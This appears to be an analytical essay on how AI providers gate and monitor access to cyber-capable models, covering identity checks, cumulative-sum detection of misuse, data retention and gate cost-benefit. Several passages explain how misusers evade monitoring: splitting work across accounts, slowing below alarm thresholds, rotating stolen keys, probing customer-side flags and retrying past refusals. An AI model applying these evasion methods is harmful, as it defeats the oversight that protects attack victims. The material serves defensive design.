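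OpenAI requires a key whose secret can't be copied to another device. When the member registers it, it must also supply signed information about the key's model so OpenAI can verify it is the right kind. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify.

The hardware key makes remote theft much harder, but it can't show that the verified person is holding it. A member can lend or sell the key, and an intruder who controls a signed-in computer may not need it. OpenAI shortens sign-in sessions to reduce the second risk.

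Members have to buy the key and look after it. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection. A member who no longer has a qualifying key registered can lose approval, and must then repeat the identity check with no guarantee of passing.

Organisations face a different risk because their software often signs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key should stop working within a week. From 15 December 2026, it will not allow long-lived keys. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval within Daybreak Red. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to this model only from network addresses the organisation has registered, so a thief would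 also have to get inside the organisation's network.

Some of these conditions are technical settings that the provider can enforce. Anthropic's console, for example, keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Others, such as background checks and company-controlled devices, depend on the organisation's promise to meet them. An operator who relies on such a promise should check from time to time that it is being kept.

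### Terms of use

The last step before approval is usually a contract. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, an organisation guarantees that its application is truthful and agrees to report any material change. It may give access only to its own staff who have a valid need. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has used its credentials without permission.

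A signature gives the operator almost no evidence about intent, since someone planning misuse will sign anything. It is useful for what it lets the operator do later. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer organisation must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. The usual limits on the organisation's liability don't apply.

These terms should worry an established company with assets and a reputation to lose, and they give its managers a reason to supervise staff, but they do little to deter a shell company with no money. An honest applicant needs a legal review and takes on a risk that is hard to estimate, because the organisation is responsible for everything done with its credentials, apparently even if they are stolen.

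### Why identity is not intent

Even perfect checks cannot detect an intention that forms after access is granted, so some verified users may still misuse the model. For example, a penetration tester may apply in good faith, then lose their job and decide to use the model to take revenge on their former employer.

Others may act under pressure. A criminal might threaten an employee, or a government might order a company to hand over its access. In an earlier version of its October rules, Anthropic said it considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to give access or divert the capabilities elsewhere. An honest applicant can score badly on this because the risk comes from other people. Someone who steals an honest user's credentials also benefits from the checks that user passed.

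These cases can easily outnumber the misusers who lie their way in. In the invented example, 2 of the 10 misusers pass the check, along with about 980,000 legitimate users. If just 1 in 100,000 of those users began misusing the model, came under pressure to do so, or lost control of their account in a year, that would add about 10 cases. The rate is hypothetical, but it illustrates why a stricter entrance check can improve the gate only up to a point. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would prevent the 2 original cases but none of the other 10.

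If a verified customer passes other people's requests through its account, the provider has checked the customer but knows nothing about the people making the requests. OpenAI therefore forbids members to resell Daybreak access, build it into products for customers, or relay outsiders' requests.

Anthropic allows approved companies to do some work for customers but requires separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the approved company's staff operate the model and review the results, so the customer receives a finished report or patch and never sends a prompt. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Checking the supplier is less useful when customers have more control over the model, because the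 customers' own intentions then matter more.

People can also hide who they are by opening fraudulent accounts under invented or borrowed identities. Such accounts are especially useful for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation needs a very large number of answers, and spreading the requests over many accounts keeps each account below the level that would attract attention. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that others had used fraudulent accounts to distil its models.

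Identity proofing works better against distillation than against the misuser in the invented example, because a distiller who needs 1,000 accounts has to pass the document check 1,000 times, while an attacker who needs one dangerous answer has to pass only once. If the check added a hypothetical $20 to the cost of each false identity, the distiller would pay an extra $20,000 and the attacker an extra $20. The extra cost may also push the distiller towards resellers, whose accounts have already passed the check.

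### What identity buys when it does not predict intent

An operator who knows who its users are gets four benefits that don't depend on guessing what they want.

Wybitul expects identity checks to deter misuse. This seems plausible for employees and licensed professionals, who could lose their careers, but the checks should be much less effective at deterring someone who uses a stolen identity or lives where no authority would act. Neither company has published a measurement of how many misusers its identity check deters, and counting applications can't show this because deterred people never apply.

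Bans also last longer when the provider checks identity. A banned user can return within minutes if opening an account takes only an email address. When the provider checks a document and a face, the user has to find another person's document and pass the face check with it. How long the ban lasts then depends on how easily people can obtain new identities.

The third benefit is account linking. If two accounts share a verified identity, the provider can combine the evidence from both and count people instead of accounts when it measures misuse. But linking requires the provider or its supplier to keep some record of the identity. Accounts at different companies also can't be linked unless the providers share information, and one person may have personal and work accounts that nothing connects.

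Identity checks help investigators trace who was responsible after an incident. They can start with a name instead of a disposable email address, and can contact the person's employer. However, the record only identifies the account holder, who may be a victim of theft. A hardware key narrows the possibilities because whoever used the account must have had the key. If an organisation has 75 approved users, investigators also need to know which of them made the request. They need the request itself too, which is one reason Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data.

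Identity checks can deter misuse before it happens, but only if users believe that someone would notice it. The provider can ban users, link their accounts and attribute misuse to them only after it has noticed something suspicious.

### How to test these checks

An operator can't tell which of its real applicants are misusers, so it has to use fake applications to measure the sensitivity of its checks. Authorised testers apply under false identities, with prepared documents and plausible companies, and the reviewers don't know which applications are fake. If the checks stop all 60 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the share that gets through is about 5% (3 divided by the number of attempts).

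That bound covers only impostors like the testers, so the operator should report results for careless and careful impostors separately. It also needs to record which check stopped each attempt. If the document check stops every tester, the purpose check hasn't been tested, and the operator should run another test in which the testers use their real identities and lie only about their work.

To measure the false-positive rate, the operator can recruit practitioners whose legitimacy it has verified in some other way and have them apply normally. If 1,000 apply and the true rate is 2%, the operator should expect about 20 refusals, and its estimate would usually fall between 1% and 3%. The sample has to include individuals, small firms and applicants from many countries, because a panel of large American companies would probably understate the rate.

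The operator can test its reviewers by giving the same application to two of them without telling either. If they often disagree, the outcome depends on who reviews the application. The operator should also try to take over its own test accounts through the support desk, because a strong document check doesn't help if an attacker can persuade support staff over the phone to reset an account.

Some problems are visible without a test. If members' requests often differ from the work they described, the purpose check may be accepting any plausible description. Many applications with near-identical descriptions, or many newly registered companies at one address, suggest that someone is creating fake applicants. A high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, because nearly all applicants are legitimate, but the check isn't working if it never stops an impostor planted to test it.

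Long queues are another warning sign because they pressure reviewers to approve or refuse applications without reading them closely. Anthropic acknowledges that demand has pushed Red Team reviews beyond their two-week target. It gives applicants access to any lower tier they qualify for while they wait, which relieves some of the pressure to rush.

Reversals can also reveal a fault, although outsiders may not be able to tell which kind. In August 2026, several users reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that they had lost access. One said that support blamed a technical fault and told them to reapply, and that the new check found them ineligible. The individual reports are unverified, but OpenAI confirms that it corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts, and was to blame for the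 disruption.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed, so the removals may have corrected earlier mistakes or cut off legitimate users. The second refusal doesn't show which happened, because OpenAI judges new applications under its current requirements, which may have changed since the first approval. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to record the reason for each decision and the version of the rules it applied. It also has to let someone review those records when a user complains, but OpenAI's support staff can neither override a verification decision nor explain the checks behind it.

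## Measuring detection delay and setting the alarm

Some misusers will get past any check. In the invented example, 2 of the 10 do, and about 10 more cases of misuse a year could arise after admission. The resulting harm depends partly on how long detection takes.

An operator can shorten the detection delay by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but it then gets more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and their results show roughly how many days an operator can save by accepting a given number of false alarms.

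### The parts of the delay

The delay starts with the first request made for a harmful purpose. Evidence then builds up until it triggers an alarm. A person reviews the case, and the provider acts.

Early requests may look just like a defender's, so misuse can go on for some time without leaving useful evidence. Signals outside the request text can help, such as an API key suddenly being active from an unfamiliar network. Anthropic says it may see the operators of an influence operation choosing targets and writing material before anything appears on social media. A ban at that point comes late in the misuse but before most of the harm.

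Evidence of misuse builds up faster when the provider observes more. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a test needs 60 observations to detect a small change. That takes two months at one observation a day, but one second at 60 observations a second. A provider that scores every request should therefore detect misuse sooner than one that samples a few, as long as each request adds new information. Better classifiers and account linking also shorten the delay.

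An outside tip can replace the alarm. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. A reporting inbox that someone checks every day is a cheap way to shorten the delay.

Review is faster when there are few false alarms and the reviewer knows the field and can see the relevant requests together. The provider can then suspend a single account almost immediately, but finding the rest of an operation takes longer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes ten days of investigation after detection, during which the company banned accounts as it identified them. Suspending the first account immediately stops some harm but also warns the operators, so the provider should decide in advance which kinds of misuse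 justify immediate suspension.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple way to decide when accumulated evidence should trigger an alarm. Applied to an AI account, the cumulative-sum test works like this:

1. At the end of each day, work out how many times likelier the day's activity would be from a misuser than from an honest user, and take the natural logarithm. This score is positive on suspicious days and negative on quiet ones.
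2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier marks each day as suspicious or quiet. Honest users have a suspicious day one time in ten, and misusers one time in two. A suspicious day is then five times likelier from a misuser and scores ln 5, or about 1.6. A quiet day scores ln(0.5/0.9), or about −0.6. The total for one account might run as follows:

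| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | quiet | suspicious | quiet | quiet | quiet | suspicious | suspicious | quiet | suspicious |
| **Total** | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

An honest account's total falls by about 0.4 a day on average, so it keeps returning to zero, while a misuser's total rises by about 0.5 a day and eventually reaches the threshold.

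The reset to zero matters most for accounts where misuse starts late. Without it, an honest user's total would fall to about −134 in a year. If a thief then took over the account, the total would take about 260 days to return to zero.

A simpler test, the Shewhart chart, compares each day's score with a threshold and ignores earlier days. Xie and colleagues point out that this loses information, which makes the chart poor at detecting small changes. A filter that judges each request separately has the same weakness.

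### Lorden's result and the price of fewer false alarms

An account that stays open long enough will eventually trigger a false alarm, however honest its user. For this reason, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, the theory measures false alarms by the mean time between them. Call this time γ, in days for one honest account. Let I be the average evidence gained per day once misuse has begun, which is the 0.5 in the example. (Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

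In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, showed that for large γ the delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

The numerator is the threshold, since setting it at ln(γ) keeps the mean time between false alarms at γ or longer. The denominator is the speed at which a misuser's total rises. With I = 0.5 and a million honest accounts, the formula gives:

| γ (days per account) | Threshold | False alarms per day, all accounts | Delay until the alarm |
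|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | about 18 days |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 10 | about 23 days |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1 | about 28 days |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds less than five days to the detection delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. At the lowest threshold, the provider would receive about 1,800 false alarms before monitoring flagged the two misusers in the example, compared with about 28 at the highest. At 100 false alarms a day, monitoring would flag about 36,000 honest accounts in a year, more than the 20,000 applicants the gate wrongly turns away.

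Lorden judged each test by its worst case, in which the change comes at the least favourable moment after the least favourable history. He showed that when γ is large, no test with the same γ has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay than Page's. Xie and colleagues report that later researchers proved a slightly modified version of Page's test exactly optimal for every γ. A cleverer statistical procedure on the same data therefore won't help much. To shorten the delay, the operator has to accept more false alarms or collect better evidence. Better evidence is the stronger option because doubling I halves the delay, from 28 days to 14 at the highest threshold, with no extra false alarms.

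The formula covers only the time until the alarm, not the wait for review. If the operator chooses the lowest threshold and gets 100 false alarms a day, but its reviewers can handle only 80 cases, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a month, a new alarm waits more than a week. After about 37 days, the wait cancels out the nine days that the low threshold saved, and it keeps growing. An operator with few reviewers may therefore act sooner with a higher threshold.

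The alarm can also have two thresholds. Reaching the lower one might trigger an automated second check of the account, and only reaching the higher one would trigger a review by a person.

### Spreading misuse over several accounts

A misuser can delay the alarm by splitting the work across accounts. Suppose someone divides it evenly among five accounts that the provider doesn't know are linked. If each account yields a fifth of the evidence, I falls to 0.1 per account, and the delay at the highest threshold rises from about 28 days to about 138. One of the five accounts may trigger an alarm earlier by chance, but that would expose only a fifth of the operation.

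Account linking restores the 28 days, because the provider can add the evidence from all five accounts into one total. It also lets the provider carry the total over when a user abandons an account and opens another. But if the provider wrongly treats fifty honest colleagues as one person because they share an office network address, their suspicious days will add up to a false alarm.

The 138-day estimate could also be too optimistic, because evidence can shrink faster than the share of misuse in each account. In an example from Xie and colleagues, measurements follow a bell curve and misuse shifts their average, so the evidence per observation is proportional to the square of the shift. If each of the five accounts also carries as much ordinary traffic as the original account did, the shift is one-fifth as large and each observation gives one twenty-fifth of the evidence. The delay is then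 about 690 days without linking the accounts and 138 days with linking. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the general point that delays are long when the change is faint.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the operator knows what honest use and misuse look like. The operator may know honest use fairly well from its own records, but it has seen only the few misusers it caught. If a new kind of misuse looks different from those cases, the true value of I may be far below the estimate.

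It also assumes that honest accounts are alike. A professional security tester often has suspicious days, so the total would rise as it does for a misuser. The operator can instead compare such users with their own past behaviour. This works well when a thief takes over an established account, but it fails when someone misuses the model from the first day, because their past behaviour is misuse too. Comparing testers with other verified testers avoids this problem, but misusers and honest testers may behave so similarly that I is small.

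The simple version of the theory treats each day's evidence as independent, but people work on projects that last for days. A researcher who spends two weeks on a sensitive topic may have ten suspicious days in a row for a single innocent reason. False alarms would then be more common than expected from γ.

The alarm fails most seriously when a misuser guesses how it works and slows down. In the example, a misuser whose activity looks suspicious on one day in five, twice the rate for honest users, would take more than five years on average to reach the highest threshold. The alarm still forces the misuser to work at less than half the original pace, but that is little protection if the misuser needs only a handful of answers.

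Attackers already disguise their activity. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist whose software rotated among stolen API keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' traffic. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until they stopped detecting it. Nothing in the report shows the group testing Anthropic's monitoring in this way, but an alarm that reacts predictably would make such testing possible.

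Misusers can also finish before the alarm goes off. In one intrusion in the same report, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days. An alarm that takes 28 days is too slow for these attacks. Automated attacks do produce far more requests, and so far more evidence, per hour, but a provider that totals its scores only once a day loses that advantage.

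### Why the provider keeps records

Page's test needs only yesterday's total and today's score, so a provider could run it without storing any prompts. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its zero-data-retention agreements. Anyone arguing for keeping the prompts themselves therefore has to point to information that the scores leave out.

A score reflects only what the classifier was set to detect when it ran. If the prompts have been deleted, investigators who learn of a new technique in March can't search February's requests for it. They also can't link accounts by comparing the work done in them, and a reviewer who receives an alarm without the requests that triggered it has little chance of telling an authorised tester from an intruder.

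Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule the company adopted on 9 June 2026 to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. The change affected organisations that previously had zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations.

Anthropic says it stores conversations because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also stretch over many sessions and accounts. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. An automated flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after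 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Keeping records for 30 days is short for detecting slow misuse. If the provider calculates its total only from the records it still holds, evidence of 0.5 a day adds up to 15 in 30 days, just above the highest threshold of 13.8. Evidence of 0.1 a day adds up to only 3, so the alarm would almost never sound, however long the misuse went on. The provider can avoid this by keeping the running total after it deletes the prompts. Evidence of 0.1 a day would then reach the threshold on day 138, but a reviewer called in that day would still see only the last 30 days of requests.

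### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their reasons. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so customers wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

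Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes it as a retreat after pressure from customers. Under EFS, customers can keep their activity data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

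The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. A customer who chose a very short retention period would make slow misuse harder to find, unless Anthropic sets a minimum.

EFS was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, Anthropic gives eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company introduced the 30-day rule so that it could search across time, and it has temporarily given up most of that ability for these customers.

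Sending flags to the customer could shorten or lengthen the review part of the delay. A bank's security team knows which tests it has authorised, can ask the employee what they were doing, and can cancel a stolen key immediately. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A flag raised on a Friday evening may wait until Monday at a company with no weekend cover.

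The customer also sees only its own part of an operation. If an attacker uses keys stolen from five companies, each company's security team may find a small anomaly and close the case. Anthropic's automated systems would have to connect the five anomalies, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether those systems can compare data held by different customers.

Sending flags to the customer works worst when the customer is the misuser. The misuser learns from a flag that the monitoring has detected something, and roughly what. A front company could use the flags to work out which activity sets off the alarm and adjust its work until the flags stop. If nobody at Anthropic sees the flags, the delay lasts until someone outside complains. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a dishonest employee works on the customer's security team, which receives the flags.

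Before admitting organisations, Anthropic asks them to fill in a form on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) application page so it can confirm that they are eligible. This increases reliance on the entrance check, which can't detect customers who decide to misuse the model later. One group that helped design EFS mentions conditions under which a person may look at the data, but the announcement doesn't specify them.

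Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. It searches related interactions for patterns of misuse while the data stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers. The signal lets the company act against a dishonest customer, but the company has to decide on little evidence or ask the customer for more.

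An operator could combine the two approaches by sending every flag to the customer and only a count of serious flags to the provider. If the count kept rising and the customer didn't explain why within a set time, the provider could suspend the account. A dishonest customer could still invent explanations, but it could no longer hide the rising count from the provider.

### How long known misuse lasted

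Published cases rarely give all the dates needed to calculate a delay. The earliest cases in the table come from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, as summarised in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025). MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, gives the month of the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* covers CrowdStrike's report on the attacks of autumn 2026. A dash means these accounts give no date.

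| Case | Start | Detection | Provider's action | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese operation against Vietnamese infrastructure | — | — | By August 2025 | Nine-month campaign |
| GTG-2002: data theft and extortion from at least 17 organisations | July 2025 | — | By August 2025 | Less than two months |
| GTG-1002: espionage against about 30 organisations | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Bans over the next ten days | Less than a month |
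| Fake news network run by a French advertising agency | Websites registered in mid-2025 | — | December 2025 or later | Probably several months |
| Key stolen by affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | — | — | December 2025 to August 2026 | About three weeks of use |
| French-speaking hacktivist using stolen keys | Spring 2026 | — | By August 2026 | One month |
| Attacks on South Korean financial firms | Late September 2026 | CrowdStrike's report, 7 October 2026 | — | Until early October |

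Only GTG-1002 has dates for the start, detection and bans, and the start is known only to the month. If the campaign began on 1 September, detection took about two weeks and the bans up to ten more days. The other durations are how long an operation lasted, which may differ from the provider's delay. The Vietnamese campaign may have begun before the attackers used Claude, and the three weeks of use on the stolen key could have ended because the victim cancelled the key.

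Anthropic says it disrupted the fake news network early, before the network could build a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. A provider can therefore stop misuse before it does much harm but long after it began, so both the harm and the delay are worth recording.

There is no published date for any action by an AI provider in the South Korean case. *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, counts at least nine banks that disclosed attacks or that local media named as targets. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. CrowdStrike traced the attacker through an internet address and folders he had left open to the public, so its discovery is not evidence of how well any AI provider's monitoring worked.

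It isn't clear which providers could have noticed the misuse. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker's hacking tool ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, probably reached through a proxy or reseller. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with models from two other companies. Several news reports say he asked "Claude" where to sell stolen Korean data, but a session in Claude Code may not have used an Anthropic model. Each company may have received only part of the work, and a reseller may have hidden the customer's identity. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remained unconfirmed.

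The typical detection delay is probably longer than known cases suggest, because slow cases take longer to enter the record and undetected cases never enter it. Suppose ten people begin misusing a model on the day of its release, and monitoring finds five after one month and the rest after a year. A report published after six months would list five cases with an average delay of one month, but the average for all ten is six and a half months.

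Deleting records can also make the detection delay look shorter than it was. If investigators can look back only 30 days, they may date the start of a two-year operation to last month.

The choice of cases could have the opposite effect, making typical detection delays look longer than they are. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, and that they aren't typical misuse. Such operations may be better hidden than the ordinary fraud that automated systems catch within hours, and so last longer. For serious misuse, undetected cases seem to be a bigger source of error than the choice of cases, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

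Staff who imitate misusers to test what monitoring catches can also measure detection delay, if the monitoring team doesn't know which accounts are theirs. The start date is certain, and the operator can record when the alarm sounded, when a reviewer opened the case and when someone suspended the account. The operator should also count the tests that monitoring missed. If monitoring catches 12 of 20 test accounts within 30 days and none of the other 8 by day 90, the median delay is at most 30 days, but the average is unknown because 8 delays haven't ended. The operator should therefore report the share caught by day 7, day 30 and day 90, separately for testers who work openly and for those who slow down or split the work over several accounts.

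## Deciding how strict the gate should be

A strict gate is most useful when misusers would do their damage before the provider could remove them. If the provider would catch them in time without it, the gate mostly turns away legitimate users. The provider therefore has to compare how long it takes to detect misuse with how quickly misuse causes harm.

### How harm depends on delay

Removing an account limits harm that accumulates over time, such as fraud, but can't undo the harm already done. A scammer who uses a model to write messages takes money from new victims each day, so removing the account on day 10 instead of day 20 roughly halves the loss.

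An intrusion does most of its damage when the attacker steals or encrypts data, which may come after days of mapping the network and writing exploits. If the provider revokes the attacker's access to the model during those days, it may prevent the harm altogether, unless the attacker can finish without the model. By the day after the theft, it is too late to prevent the harm.

A provider can't take back dangerous technical knowledge once a user has it. Someone who has learned how to make a virus spread more easily still knows how after being removed, so removal alone comes too late. They may need months to act on it, though, so the police could still stop them if the provider reports the case.

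Many capabilities allow more than one of these harms, and the operator should plan for the fastest serious one.

### The break-even base rate

A short calculation shows when a gate is worth its cost. It uses these quantities:

- p, the base rate
- s, the sensitivity of the check
- f, its false-positive rate
- k, the cost of checking one applicant
- c, the cost of one wrongful exclusion, most of which falls on the excluded user
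- H, the harm one misuser would do
- q, the chance that a misuser does the harm before the provider removes them.

Every check costs k. An applicant is legitimate with probability 1 − p, and the gate wrongly stops a legitimate applicant with probability f, at a cost of c. The expected cost per applicant is therefore k + (1 − p)fc.

The applicant is a misuser with probability p, and the gate then stops them with probability s. This prevents the harm only if the provider would have been too slow to remove them, which has probability q. The expected benefit is psqH. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and solving for p gives the break-even base rate:

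p* = (fc + k) / (sqH + fc)

The gate is worth its cost if misusers are more common than p*.

In the invented example, f = 2% and s = 80%. We also assume that a wrongful exclusion costs $500, a check costs $5, and a misuser who completes a 10-day intrusion does $10 million of harm. If the provider is equally likely to catch an active misuser on any day, the chance that the misuser is still undetected after 10 days is q = exp(−10/mean delay).

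| Mean detection delay | Chance of finishing before removal (q) | Break-even base rate (p*) | Worth its cost at 1 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.7% | about 1 in 3,600 | No |
| 20 days | 61% | about 1 in 323,000 | Yes |

For a million applicants, the gate costs about $15 million: $5 million for the checks and about $10 million for 20,000 wrongful exclusions. It stops 8 misusers, who would have done about $48.5 million of harm before removal with a mean detection delay of 20 days, or about $540,000 with a delay of 2 days. At this base rate, the gate is worth its cost when the mean delay exceeds about 6 days.

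For dangerous knowledge, q is 1 however fast the provider acts, so p* is about 1 in 533,000. For fraud, the average loss before removal replaces qH. A fraudster who takes $10,000 a day for 20 days does $200,000 of harm, which gives a p* of about 1 in 10,700. The same gate is then worthwhile only if fraudsters are at least that common among applicants.

Fast intrusions are closer to the case of dangerous knowledge, because removing the attackers often comes too late to prevent the harm. The attackers in Anthropic's report who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours would finish before being removed about 94% of the time, even if removal took an average of 2 days. A provider that detects misuse within days may therefore still need a strict gate if attackers need only hours.

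The formula for q also assumes that detection is as likely on the first day as on the tenth. Page's test is less likely to detect misuse in the first days, because it needs time to accumulate evidence. At the highest threshold in the earlier example, where the delay is about 28 days, the alarm would catch only about 1% of misusers within 10 days, while the formula gives 30%. An operator should therefore measure q directly, by having staff imitate misusers and counting how many are still active when a real task would be finished.

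### Lenient and strict settings

A gate can have a positive net benefit and still be too strict. Suppose the operator can also choose a lenient setting, which stops 60% of misusers and 0.5% of legitimate users, or a strict one, which stops 90% of misusers and 5% of legitimate users. The last three columns show the net benefit for a million applicants, 10 of whom are misusers.

| Setting | Cost of the gate | 10-day intrusion, 2-day delay | 10-day intrusion, 20-day delay | Harm on the first answer |
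|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | $7.5 million | −$7.1 million | $28.9 million | $52.5 million |
| **Original** | $15 million | −$14.5 million | $33.5 million | $65 million |
| **Strict** | $30 million | −$29.4 million | $24.6 million | $60 million |

With a 20-day delay, the strict gate still prevents harm worth more than the gate costs, but the original gate has a larger net benefit. Moving to the strict setting stops one more misuser, which prevents about $6 million of harm, but it also wrongly excludes 30,000 more people, which costs $15 million. The operator should compare the added benefit and added cost each time it considers a stricter setting, instead of asking only whether the gate as a whole is worthwhile.

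When an answer causes the harm immediately, stopping one more misuser is worth the full $10 million, which is still less than $15 million. If the harm were $20 million, the strict setting would be the best of the three. Faster or larger harm therefore justifies a stricter gate only if the stricter setting stops enough additional misusers.

The calculation leaves out the extra false alarms that a shorter delay may bring, so it makes fast detection look cheaper than it is.

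### Displacement and the lag of open-weight models

The calculation so far assumes that misusers who fail the check give up. If a share D of them get an equivalent capability elsewhere, the benefit falls to psqH(1 − D). The same expression holds if users the provider removes later also move elsewhere at that rate. With the 20-day delay, the example's gate stops being worth its cost once D reaches about 69%.

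Misusers may switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. How long a gate remains useful therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

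Price and built-in refusals would do little to stop misusers. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as GLM-5.2. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

If open models keep trailing closed ones by this much, a gate on a capability released in January could lose much of its value between May and August. But AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test gives some reason to expect a longer lag. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet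 on offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading US models.

The lag between closed and open-weight models may differ for other capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, using external data. In biology it may be shorter. Zhang cites an August 2025 test in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. This result is a reason not to apply the cyber figure to biology, though one benchmark can't show that the two models would help a real misuser equally.

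An operator should therefore review a gate whenever a new open model comes close to matching the gated model on the gated capability itself, rather than on a fixed date. Such a model also lowers the cost of wrongly excluding legitimate users, because they can download it too. If c fell from $500 to $100, the gate in the example would remain worthwhile until displacement reached about 86%.

A gate that lasts only a few months can still have lasting benefits, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same capability. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. The benefit depends on who gets access, since a gate that keeps out hospitals and small software projects delays them as well as attackers.

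### Rules before the act and liability after it

Economists have long compared rules that apply before anyone acts with making people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a journal the following year, identified four considerations:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for the harm in full
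- whether the party might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage when private parties know the risks best, because each can adjust its behaviour to its own situation. It also costs less to run in one respect, because nobody has to go to court unless harm occurs, whereas a rule has to be applied to everyone. A gate also has to be applied to everyone, so nearly all of the example's $5 million for checks is spent on legitimate applicants. Rules have the advantage when the party responsible for the harm is too poor to pay damages or too hard to find.

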